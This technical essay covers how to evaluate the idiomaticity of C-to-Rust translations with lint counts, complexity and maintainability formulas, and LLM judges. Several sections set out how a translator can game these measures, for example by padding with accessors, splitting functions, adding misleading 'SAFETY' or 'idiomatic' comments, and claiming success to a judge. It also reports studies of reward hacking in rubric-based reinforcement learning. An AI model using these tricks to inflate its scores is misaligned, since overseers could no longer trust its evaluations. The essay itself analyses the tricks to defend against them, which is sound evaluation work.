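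Okhravi and colleagues advise studying the C first, and a reader can build a check on that advice. For each function, the reader lists the workarounds that C required, such as an output parameter, a status code or a cleanup routine, and marks each one as gone, moved or kept in the Rust. The "moved" category is useful for identifying cosmetic rewrites, such as an output parameter that became a locked global, a pointer that became an index, or raw-memory code that now sits under a safe signature. For every item kept or moved, the reader asks whether anything still requires it. On a large program, this would be feasible only for a sample of functions.

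### When the Rust should stay close to the C

Sometimes a translation does have to keep the C interface, most clearly when it is a library that existing C programs call. Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, ran C2SaferRust on the TRACTOR benchmark and found that it tried to make signatures idiomatic by changing C character pointers to slices. The resulting libraries no longer linked with the code that called them. C2SaferRust passed 154 of 338 test cases, compared with 204 for the C2Rust output that it starts from.

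Schesch and Ernst's own translator, ACTOR, gets different instructions for libraries. It must keep the exact C signatures, the order of error checks and even the bugs, but should use safe Rust internally where possible. The Rust therefore has to match the C only in what can be observed from outside the library, and the rest of the design is open.

Requiring exact output can also restrict how a program works internally. One of the benchmark's projects is SPHINCS+, a digital signature scheme whose hashes must match the C version's bit for bit. Schesch and Ernst note that even simple tests fail unless the Rust follows the same algorithm. A structural comparison would therefore show a close match between the C and a correct translation, though the Rust could still express the algorithm with slices and typed errors.

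Reviewers may also prefer Rust that closely matches the C. Arvinte and Cornelius want a translation to stay stable as it progresses, so that a Rust developer can review and modify it more easily. If the C program is still receiving bug fixes, matching functions also make it easier to copy a fix to the Rust version.

The strongest argument for staying close to the C structure is that it allows migration in stages. Sartakov's method begins with C2Rust's complete translation, which works but is unidiomatic. A language model then rewrites one function at a time, starting with those that call no others. After each change, the program must compile, meet the idiomaticity criteria and carry real network traffic for at least 30 seconds. If something breaks, the last change is the most likely cause, which is how the locking mistakes were found. *SACTOR* also first produces an unidiomatic version to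 preserve behaviour, then refines it.

Code can look worse during such a migration than after it. Iodine needed wrappers that converted C pointers to slices and back, and extra globals to hold tables of functions, so that old and new code could run together until Sartakov's team removed them. A score taken halfway would have penalised this temporary code, and a translator trained on that score might learn never to write it.

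Translation can also be staged by feature instead of by function. Wang and colleagues first strip the C interpreter down to a minimal version, which for mujs can do little more than print text. Reboot translates that version and then restores the features one at a time, testing a complete program at each step. Because no Rust function has to match a particular C function, the agents can reorganise the code as they go.

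Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines this way. All six translations passed the tests supplied to the system, but they passed only 62% to 92% of a separate set that it never saw. Restructuring may not have caused those failures, since the experiment didn't compare the same programs with and without it. The failures are still a reason to be cautious about redesigning poorly tested code.

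A scorer can account for these cases by listing the exceptions before translation starts, as with the numeric constants that warrant an allow attribute. The list might contain a library's exported symbols and any algorithm whose output must match exactly. For a staged migration, it would also name the temporary wrappers and the stage at which each must be removed. The scorer then penalizes only C structure that isn't on the list.

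## Complexity and maintainability scores

Researchers often measure the complexity and maintainability of translated Rust instead of counting the C structure that survives, because ready-made tools compute these scores, while the counts require custom scripts. The scores measure size, branching and, in one case, comments. They don't measure design directly, so a function can score well whether it returns an `Option` or writes its answer through an output parameter.

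### Four scores and their formulas

Cyclomatic complexity is meant to count the separate paths through a function. The 1976 definition, given in Rascal's *McCabe's cyclomatic complexity*, treats the function as a graph, with steps as nodes and the jumps between them as edges. The score is edges − nodes + 2. For ordinary functions, this equals the number of decision points, such as `if` and `while`, plus one. Okhravi and colleagues use the tool Lizard to calculate it for both the C program and the Rust translation, and average it over all the functions in a project.

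Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds one for each control structure and one more for each level of nesting around it, so an `if` inside two nested loops adds three. A function without branches scores 0.

Halstead volume measures how much code there is to read. It counts operators (such as `+`) and operands (such as variables and numbers). With *N* of them in total and *n* distinct ones:

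*V* = *N* × log₂ *n*

Halstead volume is roughly the number of bits needed to store the program. Halstead effort multiplies this volume by an estimate of difficulty.

The maintainability index combines several measures into one number, and higher is better. According to *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”* (2014), Oman and Hagemeister derived it from Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal in the late 1980s. Engineers rated each system's maintainability from 1 to 100, and a regression found the combination of metrics that best matched their ratings. The formula predates Rust, so it wasn't fitted to any Rust code.

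Rustine's developers and the researchers behind *Beyond Source Code* both use a variant named after the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which they calculate with Mozilla's tool rust-code-analysis. Mozilla's *Supported Metrics* lists the index without a formula, but the source code of *rust-code-analysis 0.0.24* contains it:

MI = 171 − 5.2 log₂ *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 log₂ *L* + 50 sin √(2.4 *c*)

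Here *V* is the Halstead volume, *G* the total cyclomatic complexity, *L* the number of lines and *c* the share of comment lines. The code calls *c* `comments_percentage`, but it holds a ratio, so 20% is 0.2. With a percentage, the sine term would oscillate, adding 30 points at 20% and subtracting 49 at 10%.

### Lower complexity with the same signature

Both complexity scores rank the redesigned version C of `max_of` ahead of versions A and B. But a translator can get close to its scores without changing the function's signature:

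```rust
pub fn max_of(v: &[i32], n: i32, out: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    if n <= 0 {
        return -1;
    }
    let mut max = v[0];
    (1..n as usize).for_each(|i| max = max.max(v[i]));
    *out = max;
    0
}
```

| Version of `max_of` | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Status code, output parameter and separate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | all kept |
| B | 3 | 3 | all kept |
| the version above | 2 | 1 | all kept |
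| C | 1 | 0 | all gone |

These are hand counts, and a tool that treats closures as separate functions would give slightly different figures. The scores fall because `for_each` and `max` are method calls, which don't count as decision points. The new line is tidier than the old loop but keeps most of the C design.

Halstead volume can even reward worse code. Reusing a name lowers the volume because it reduces the number of distinct operands, while the length of names has no effect. A function with 200 operators and operands, 40 of them distinct, has a volume of 1,064. If the translator reuses a few variables for unrelated purposes and cuts the distinct count to 32, the volume falls to 1,000, but the function is harder to follow.

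### Averages and split functions

Averaging cyclomatic complexity over functions rewards a project for having many trivial ones. Suppose a project has one function with a complexity of 20. Adding nine accessors, which only return a field and have a complexity of 1, lowers the average to (20 + 9) / 10 = 2.9. The project then looks very simple, although the original function is as complex as before.

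Average cognitive complexity is even easier to dilute because an accessor scores 0. The TRACTOR rubric gives about 0.7 per method as the idiomatic baseline and treats 1.0 or less as a good sign. If one function scores 20, adding 19 accessors brings the average down to 1.0.

Splitting a function also lowers the averages. In a hypothetical example, a translator splits an uncommented 100-line function into four. Each new function needs its own signature and closing brace, and the functions have to call each other, so the total grows to 112 lines.

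| Score | One function | Four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, average | 20 | 5.75 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, total | 20 | 23 |
| Halstead volume, average | 2,990 | 705 |
| Halstead volume, whole file | 2,990 | 3,391 |
| Maintainability index, average | −1 | 43 |
| Maintainability index, whole file | −1 | −6 |

Every average improves and every whole-file score gets worse, except that total cognitive complexity can also improve. Moving nested code into its own function removes the nesting penalty, which can lower the total.

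Splitting a long function is often good advice, and an old Clippy lint in Rust's source repository recommended it whenever a function's cyclomatic complexity was too high. But the benefit depends on where the function is split. Rustine, described in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, splits very large C functions before translation so that they fit into the language model's context window. It moves blocks of code into helper functions that return nothing and pass results back through pointers. If the Rust keeps those signatures, the average complexity per function falls while the number of output parameters rises.

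### Points for comments

Adding comments to unchanged code raises the maintainability index. When comments make up 20% of the lines, the comment term adds 50 sin √0.48, or 31.9 points.

The net gain depends on where the comments are. The line counter in *rust-code-analysis 0.0.24* counts comments whether they follow code or have their own lines, and the total number of lines includes comments and blanks. Comments at the ends of existing lines therefore raise the score by the full 31.9 points. Comments on their own lines make the program a quarter longer, which lowers the score by 16.2 × log₂ 1.25 = 5.2 points and leaves a gain of 26.7.

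| Final share of comment lines | Gain, comments at the ends of code lines | Gain, comments on their own lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 17.0 | 15.8 |
| 10% | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| 20% | 31.9 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 44.5 | 28.3 |

Version A of `max_of` is 15 lines long, so three end-of-line comments would raise its index by 31.9 points, even if all three were wrong. (Comments may also sway a model judge.)

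Layout also affects the score. Halving the number of lines adds 16.2 points, so a translator can raise the score by deleting blank lines or putting several statements on one line.

Other tools give different results for the same code. *kimun 0.14.0* also calculates an SEI index, but it uses natural logarithms and converts the comment percentage to radians, which makes a 20% share worth 40 points. CQSE has criticized the index, complaining that tools adjust the formula arbitrarily. A published maintainability index therefore means little without the tool's name and version.

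### Rustine's readability results

The Rustine paper uses cognitive complexity, Halstead metrics and the SEI maintainability index to measure readability. Rustine's translations had lower cognitive complexity than those of each of the six earlier translators on the projects they shared. They also had better Halstead and maintainability scores than the translations from every tool except RustMamp, which has GPT-4o write the Rust from scratch.

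The advantage over C2Rust's output probably reflects a real difference in readability. In the program xzoom, C2Rust turned one C expression that looks up a pixel into 17 lines with seven pointer calculations. Code like that is hard to read, and it has high length and volume scores.

The RustMamp exception is based on a single project, the compression program bzip2, which is the only one RustMamp translated. RustMamp's version has a higher maintainability index and a slightly lower Halstead score than Rustine's, but it also has 974 lines of unsafe code and 372 unsafe calls, compared with 114 and 130 in Rustine's. Neither formula distinguishes safe operations from unsafe ones, so choosing between the translations on these two scores would have favored the one with over eight times as many lines of unsafe code.

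*Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* compares the readability of Rustine's output only with that of other translators' output, so the comparison doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that Rustine's output approaches the quality of hand-written Rust.

### Results with and without a specification

*Beyond Source Code* reports the same kinds of scores for GPT-5.2's translations from C code, from a specification, or from both. These are the averages per program for the 285 programs that passed their tests in all three settings, with specifications that the researchers had checked against the tests:

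| Score | Code only | Code and specification | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability index | 30.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, total | 19.7 | 16.6 | 17.2 |
| Cognitive complexity, total | 24.6 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Halstead volume | 2,961 | 2,436 | 2,411 |
| Halstead effort | 209,262 | 147,127 | 131,949 |
| Lines | 97.7 | 82.1 | 85.0 |
| Comment lines | 8.7 | 9.1 | 11.0 |

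Translations from code alone did worst on every row, as they did on Clippy warnings and surviving C structure, so the scores can be used to identify the most C-like setting. They are less helpful for comparing the other two settings, because translations from specifications alone have higher complexity and a lower maintainability index than those from code and specification together, even though they did better on Clippy warnings and surviving C structure.

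The researchers attribute the extra complexity to bounds checks and to wrapping values in `Option`. The differences are small, but they are in the wrong direction for a measure of idiomaticity. Rewarding a translator for low complexity would discourage the use of `Option`, which the TRACTOR rubric calls for.

Comments explain part of the advantage of specifications over code-only translation. In a separate comparison on 193 programs, with specifications written by GPT-4o-mini, the index averaged 48.6 for specifications alone and 38.9 for code alone. Applying the formula to the average measurements gives a gap of about 12 points rather than 9.7, because a score calculated from averages isn't the average of the scores. About half of those 12 points come from the larger share of comments. Comments can't explain the whole advantage, because specifications also scored significantly better on the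 original version of the index, which has no comment term.

The index of 48.6 was the highest in any setting, but it came from translations based on the least reliable specifications. Only 221 of the 300 programs passed their tests, compared with 286 when the researchers had checked and refined the specifications. The failures didn't lower the index because it was calculated only on programs that passed in every setting.

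*Beyond Source Code* also compares its scores with a threshold of 65, below which it considers maintainability low. This threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which formula it was meant for. A program with the average measurements of the code-only translations in the 193-program comparison scores 29 on rust-code-analysis's SEI index, but it would score 79 if the formula used natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. The same program scores 32 on the Visual Studio version of the index, which runs from 0 to 100. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) rates any score of 20 or more on that version as green, its best category.

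### Using the scores as alarms

*Beyond Source Code* describes its complexity and maintainability scores as structural approximations, because rust-code-analysis doesn't capture ownership, lifetimes or how traits select code. A reviewer can still use the scores to decide which code to inspect.

Before scoring, an evaluator should remove all comments and run the standard formatter. Dropping only the comment term from the formula isn't enough, because comments would still count as lines and well-documented code would score worse. Comments are better judged separately, by someone who checks whether they are true.

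A report should give the spread of complexity as well as the average. For the project with nine accessors, the average is 2.9, the median is 1 and the maximum is 20. Only the maximum shows that one function needs attention. Weighting each function by its length also helps, because if the complex function has 100 lines and each accessor has three, the weighted average is about 16.

For the maximum, Klocwork's *McCabe Cyclomatic Complexity* gives rough bands: up to 10 is low risk, 11 to 20 moderate, 21 to 50 high, and above 50 untestable. The TRACTOR rubric similarly discourages functions of more than 30 statements. A translator can meet either limit by splitting a function, so a reviewer should check whether the new helpers have clear purposes or just pass mutable references around.

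The C original is a useful comparison because some problems are complicated in any language. If a C function and its Rust counterpart both have a complexity of 18, the translator may have copied the branches one by one, or the task may need them. If the Rust function has a complexity of 2, it may use iterators well, or its logic may have moved into helpers or be missing.

A lower complexity score than the C program's does not by itself show that a translation is good. *Evaluation of Rust code verbosity, understandability and complexity*, which appears to be the source of the rubric's 0.7 baseline, found that Rust code generally had better cyclomatic, Halstead and maintainability scores than C, and that its cognitive complexity was the lowest of all the languages compared. Here too, human-written Rust for a similar task is a better baseline than the C program alone.

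If a reward must include one of these scores, it can subtract points for any function above a high limit, such as 20, and give nothing for improvements below it. A translator can then raise its reward by simplifying its worst functions, but not by adding accessors or reducing an ordinary function's score from 8 to 3.

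## Using a language model to rate idiomaticity

Lint counts and complexity scores don't reflect that version B of `max_of` still returns -1 and writes its answer through an output parameter. A language model can flag the signature. It can also identify problems that no lint covers, as GPT-4o did with error handling in the coreutils translations. Model ratings may also match human opinion more closely than warning counts do. Okhravi and colleagues cite a study of four cohorts in which human graders gave lower scores to code with more linter warnings, but the correlation was weak.

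However, a judge also reads comments, names and documentation, which a translator can edit without changing the design. No known published experiment measures how much this raises the ratings of Rust translations. The available evidence concerns judges of code in other languages and of medical and scientific answers.

### Designing the judge

A judge can either score each translation by itself or pick the better of two, and picking seems easier. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, built AXIOMBench, a set of 1,962 programs in Python, Java and C++. An experienced programmer rated each one from 0 to 5 by how much work it would need before release. The researchers then tried three judging methods with two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

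Excluding programs that solved the wrong problem, the judges' scores had rank correlations of 33% to 49% with the human ratings, where 100% would mean the same order. Agreement on the scores themselves was lower, from −9% to 32%. All the judges were too harsh, with average scores between 1.4 and 2.4, compared with the human average of 2.9. Uniform harshness does little damage to a reward because it lowers every candidate's score equally, but it matters if a revision loop stops only when the judge gives a 4.

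Comparing translations takes more model calls than scoring each one separately. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 calls, or 380 with each pair in both orders. Comparing each candidate with one fixed translation, in both orders, takes 40.

Showing both orders is worth the extra model calls, because judges often change their choice when the programs swap places. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges pairs of code suggestions that a developer had already chosen between. When the task was to edit existing code, GPT-5 agreed with the developer on 53.4% of the pairs for which it made the same choice in both orders. Across all pairs, the agreement rate was only 40.8%, apparently because a changed choice counted as an error.

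The prompt can contain an open question, such as how idiomatic the code is, or a rubric. With a rubric, the judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. The marks show why a translation scored well, but the translator can also learn exactly what to write through its scores.

A judge can assess how idiomatic the Rust is without seeing the C source, but it can't tell a leftover status code from one that a library's callers still require. Providing the C source lets the judge work out which parts of the C design survived. The prompt should then explain that only the behaviour has to match (plus the interface, for a library), or the judge may reward translations for resembling the C.

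For a large program, the evaluator has to decide how much code to show the judge at once. C2Rust's translation of `tail` has 14,423 lines, and the coreutils researchers gave GPT-4o their programs in chunks. A judge that sees only one chunk may miss an unsafe wrapper that never calls the safe function, because the two can be in different files. It also can't verify a comment about what callers guarantee. Giving the judge one function at a time, along with its C original, its callers and the types it uses, avoids some of these problems but makes the prompt longer.

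A rating can also draw on several judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes SWE-Judge, which combines strategies such as direct assessment, checks for equivalent behaviour and test generation to bring its ratings of code patches closer to human ones. More complex methods can have mixed results, though. One method tested on AXIOMBench lets a model use tools and then has several judges discuss the score. With DeepSeek, it raised the rank correlation from 40% to 49% compared with a simple prompt, but lowered agreement on the scores from 32% to 20%.

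### Agreement with human readers

Model judges can agree closely with people when the criteria are concrete. *PRBench* (2025) had models and experts decide whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in a rubric. Across 101 tasks, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 between each model and the experts and 0.59 between experts.

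There is similar evidence for code. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge on a benchmark of 115 patches, using rubrics that people had checked. The judge disagreed with the human consensus on 25 patches. In ten of these cases it missed or misapplied a rubric requirement, and in nine the disagreement was over changes beyond the problem the patch was supposed to fix.

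Model judges agree much less with programmers' preferences. In the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, which used about 500 pairs for each of three kinds of task, the best judges did only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance. Some disagreement is to be expected, since a majority of human annotators matched the developer's choice only 67% to 83% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. But some of the judges' disagreements with developers were systematic. They gave more weight to explanation than developers did in chat replies, and too little weight to explicit, clear code in edits and completions.

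Two tests in AXIOMBench come closer to the problem of cosmetic rewrites. In the first, every program worked, but some had flaws such as single-letter names, duplicated code or deep nesting, and judges had to pick out the high-quality ones. They scored 5% to 15% on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect. In the second, judges had to decide whether a flawed program needed a structural redesign or only a local fix, and no method scored above 10%.

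A judge has to make that distinction to tell versions A and B of `max_of` from version C. The judges did better at deciding whether a program worked, where those given a simple prompt scored 35% to 40%. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges without a detailed definition of quality rely on superficial features, such as missing comments.

None of these benchmarks compares judges with experienced Rust reviewers, and no such comparison appears to exist for idiomaticity. Anyone who uses a judge for C-to-Rust translation therefore needs some human ratings of their own.

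### What comments, names and unused code do to a verdict

The clearest experiment on surface features is in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Six models judged whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct, before and after a change to each program's text that left its behaviour the same. The study used 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions in each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, with all the original comments removed.

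These are the results for four of the judges on incorrect Python programs. A lower figure means the judge accepted more incorrect programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.1% | 63.5% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| comment claiming the code is correct | 51.0% | 51.8% | 65.3% | 58.1% |
| comment implying an expert author | 60.8% | 60.2% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
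| random 24-letter variable names | 55.4% | 51.8% | 69.0% | 81.9% |
| one unused function | 67.2% | 56.8% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| comment implying a beginner | 71.0% | 67.8% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| comments describing a different task | 82.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% |

The two-word claim of correctness had a large effect on all four judges, and the hint of expertise had a much smaller one. Using a bigger model gave no protection. Averaged over all the languages, comments describing the wrong task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1.

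The two-word comment made the judges more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs, without making them much worse at distinguishing the two. GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct Python programs without the comment and 92.2% with it. Its acceptance of incorrect programs rose from 36.9% to 49.0%, so the gap between the two rates shrank only slightly, from 47.8 points to 43.2. For Claude, the gap grew from 44.9 points to 48.1.

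If the judge's score were used as a reward, candidates with the comment would have an unfair advantage over those without it, and selection or training would favour them. The comment would then spread until every candidate had it. At that point it would no longer help, and the judge would rank candidates about as well as it did without the comment.

Longer names and more unused code also made the judge more lenient. Moon and colleagues tested both with Gemini on the Python programs. Random one-letter names made Gemini stricter, but random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. When each program contained eight unused functions, Gemini rejected 46.7% of the incorrect programs, down from 63.5%. Extra length may explain part of this, since judges of ordinary text also tend to prefer longer answers.

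These judges assessed correctness, which doesn't depend on comments, but a judge of quality should respond to some of the same changes because comments affect readability. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, asked nine models to score 12 Java classes from 0 to 100. They then removed the comments, replaced the names with obscure ones, or fixed the problems that a static analyser had reported. All nine models responded to each kind of change. A judge of readability can reasonably lower the score of a class with meaningless names, but a judge of how much C structure survives in a translation should give the same answer whatever the names are.

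*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that renaming identifiers can change a model's answers even to questions about a program's behaviour, which the renaming doesn't affect. The paper treats names as useful clues that aren't always right.

Text outside the code can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) attached short notes to pairs of programs without changing the programs. Some notes, for example, described one program as a refined revision or as the work of a well-known model. A note that praised one program's rich formatting and trivia cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. In a translation pipeline, the summary an agent writes when it finishes a task could have a similar effect if the judge sees it, since the agent can describe its own work as a thorough idiomatic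 redesign.

### Writing for the judge

To see how these effects could add up, suppose a translator starts with the safe wrapper around C2Rust's raw-pointer version of `max_of` and improves only what a judge will notice:

```rust
/// Finds the maximum using safe, idiomatic, zero-cost Rust.
///
/// # Errors
///
/// Returns an error if the input is invalid.
pub fn max_of(values: &[i32], count: i32, maximum: &mut i32) -> i32 {
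    // SAFETY: All pointers are valid and all invariants are upheld.
    unsafe { max_of_raw(values.as_ptr(), count, maximum) }
}
```

The opening comment asserts that the design is idiomatic, just as the two-word claim asserts that the code is correct. The claim of idiomaticity is harder for a judge to refute, because there is no test of idiomaticity that the code could fail.

The "# Errors" heading meets a level 3 descriptor in the TRACTOR rubric, but the sentence under it doesn't mention -1 or explain what makes an input invalid. In Rust documentation, this heading normally introduces the errors returned in a `Result`, but this function doesn't return a `Result`.

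The `SAFETY` comment mentions invariants without stating any. It is also false, because nothing enforces the limit on `count`. The rubric puts a brief comment that doesn't state the invariant at level 2, but a judge that only checks whether there is a comment will give it level 3.

A translator can also add fashionable constructs. It could define a `MaxFinder` trait (a set of methods that several types can share), implement it for a single type and create values of that type with a builder (a helper for constructing complicated values). The rubric lists traits with one implementation as an anti-idiom, and at level 4 it rules out a builder for a struct with two fields. But these constructs are common in well-known Rust libraries, so a judge may associate them with skilled work. They also make the program longer, as the unused functions did in Moon and colleagues' experiment.

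The three versions of `max_of` show how far surface features can take a translation. Five descriptors from the rubric apply to them, and a judge could check all five without thinking about the design:

| Descriptor | A | B | C | What a closer reading of B finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy reports nothing | no | yes | yes | an allow attribute silences it |
| parameters use slices | yes | yes | yes | the separate count is still there |
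| iterator methods appear | no | yes | yes | `for_each` runs over index numbers |
| public items have doc comments | no | yes | yes | the comment doesn't explain -1 |
| no magic values for errors | no | no | yes | it still returns -1 |

Version A meets one descriptor, version B four and version C all five, so the cosmetic rewrite closes three quarters of the gap between the line-by-line translation and the redesign. Version B would arguably meet the fifth descriptor if it returned `Result<(), i32>` instead of a status code, even with the output parameter and the separate count still in place. This tally is the author's own, and a capable judge might well recognize that version B's changes are cosmetic, but the AXIOMBench results are a reason to check.

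### Training against a judge

A judge that works well on ordinary translations may stop working once a translator trains against it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers everything that raises the judge's score without improving true quality, including length, flattery and claims of success. Training raises the total, and it can do so by increasing either true quality or bias. Gaming occurs when bias grows while true quality stays level or falls.

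Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they use a stronger judge as a stand-in. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs the reward came from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and in others from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades never influenced the training.

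Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | rose from 63% to 75% |
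| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The same model's performance on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the stronger judge, performance was still improving at the end of training, so a good judge can produce real gains. However, the panel still rejected at least 15% of the new credits.

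Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused only 4.4%. The model being trained therefore had many opportunities to receive undeserved credit, even though the overall agreement might have seemed adequate to someone choosing a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the judge's mistake. The Rust examples in this table are invented, but the percentages are theirs:

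| Mistake | Share | How it might look in a Rust translation |
|---|---|---|
| crediting a criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | the criterion asks for a `SAFETY` comment that states the invariant, and there is a comment but no invariant |
| treating something unstated as if it were there | 34.6% | the documentation mentions invalid input, and the judge assumes that it explains the error codes |
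| accepting something related instead of the thing itself | 29.4% | the criterion asks for iteration over values, and the code iterates over index numbers |

The proportions hardly changed during training or between the two judges. Since OpenAI made both judges, this doesn't prove that models from other companies make the same mistakes.

A stronger judge also can't make up for a poor rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers covered more of what the rubric listed but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A Rust rubric could have the same effect if its criteria are mostly about whether things are present (doc comments, headings, conversions, tests).

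Models can also learn to claim success because the claim is rewarded. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes training in which a model earned credit by asserting that its answers were correct. At one point in a run, all eight answers received full marks for 41.2% of questions. For those questions, the rubric could not distinguish good answers from bad ones, and only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could still separate them.

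Anyone who trains a translator this way should therefore have a second judge grade samples throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 steps, with a stronger judge from a different model family. It tracks the second judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. The warning sign is the two scores moving apart, such as when one rises while the other falls. A judge that is always a little generous would produce a constant gap, which isn't a concern.

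Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's best score, so it could help decide when to stop training. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

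### Removing comments and normalising names

The most direct fix is to delete comments before passing the code to the judge. Without its comments, the wrapper above is just a call to `max_of_raw` inside an unsafe block. Doc comments in attribute form (`#[doc = "..."]`) have to be removed too, as do READMEs, package descriptions and the translator's own summary. Claims about the code can still remain in error messages or function names such as `idiomatic_max_of`.

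Stripping comments also removes real documentation. Version C, for example, has an accurate and useful comment that the function returns `None` for an empty slice. `SAFETY` comments may contain the only explanation of why an unsafe block is sound, and reviewers need the comments that justify `allow` attributes.

Judging the code twice solves most of this problem. In one pass, the judge gets the code without comments and rates ownership, types and control flow. In the other, it gets the comments too and rates only whether they are true and useful. The evaluator can also apply the whole rubric with and without comments and compare the structural ratings. If version B's rating for types falls when its comments are removed, the comments were inflating that rating.

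Normalising names means replacing them by a fixed rule, so that `values` and `v` both become `p1`. Once versions A and B have the same names and no comments or attributes, they differ only in the loop and the final `return`. A judge should then be much less likely to prefer B by a wide margin.

Names are part of good code, and normalising them removes information that judges use. Moon and colleagues found that meaningless names also shift verdicts, in a direction that depends on the names' length, so every candidate needs the same naming scheme. Scores for normalised code should not be compared with scores for ordinary code. A library's exported names have to stay as they are. The judge should rate names separately, using the original code.

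### Asking for evidence and surviving C structure

Another fix is to make the judge quote the lines that justify each mark. *OPD Before RL* regraded its suspect answers with a judge whose prompt described the shortcut and required supporting quotations. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Most of the drop came before a later step checked the quotations, so it isn't clear how much was due to the quoting and how much to the warning in the prompt. The lower scores also aren't necessarily more accurate.

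For Rust, a program can check that each quoted line exists and reject comments as evidence for anything except documentation. To credit version B with typed errors, a judge would then have to quote its signature, which ends in `-> i32`. The judge could still quote a real line that doesn't support its claim, such as the `for_each` line as evidence of idiomatic iteration, and pass the check. Quoting also makes the judge's answers longer and therefore more expensive.

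It may be better to ask the judge for a list of C leftovers in the translation, such as status codes and output parameters, than for a rating. For each one, the judge would give a line number and note whether anything still requires it. The scorer can check much of this list against its own counts. The judge is mainly useful for the notes, because deciding whether a feature is still necessary requires understanding the program.

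The AXIOMBench results give some support to this approach, because the judges were better at answering questions with a verifiable answer than at rating quality. Nobody appears to have tested it on C-to-Rust translations. If the prompt names only certain features, a translator can game that list as it could game the counts. The prompt should therefore end by asking for any other design that only makes sense in C, even though the answers will be harder to check.

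The rubric itself may also need repair. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for fixing a rubric's defects before training starts, instead of only limiting the damage afterwards. For example, the criterion "Has a `SAFETY` comment" could become "the `SAFETY` comment names the condition that makes this block sound, and the surrounding code guarantees it". *Rubric Dropout* instead hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. This makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to the rubric, but it doesn't add any missing criteria.

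### Reference translations and other judges

A judge can also compare a translation with a good one. In AXIOMBench's test of picking out high-quality programs, formulas that only measured textual similarity to a reference program scored 25% to 33%, while the judges scored 5% to 15%. The test favored the formulas, though. Wang and colleagues made the flawed programs by altering good ones, and the references were among the good programs, so similarity to the reference was bound to reveal some of the damage. Two idiomatic translations of the same C program, by contrast, could look quite different from each other.

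Human raters benefited from a reference too. The main rater for AXIOMBench saw how each program differed from a good version of it and needed only about 25 seconds per program. Raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 196. But a translated program seldom comes with a good version that is only a few edits away. Someone has to write the reference, which is realistic for a few dozen functions but not for a program of 100,000 lines.

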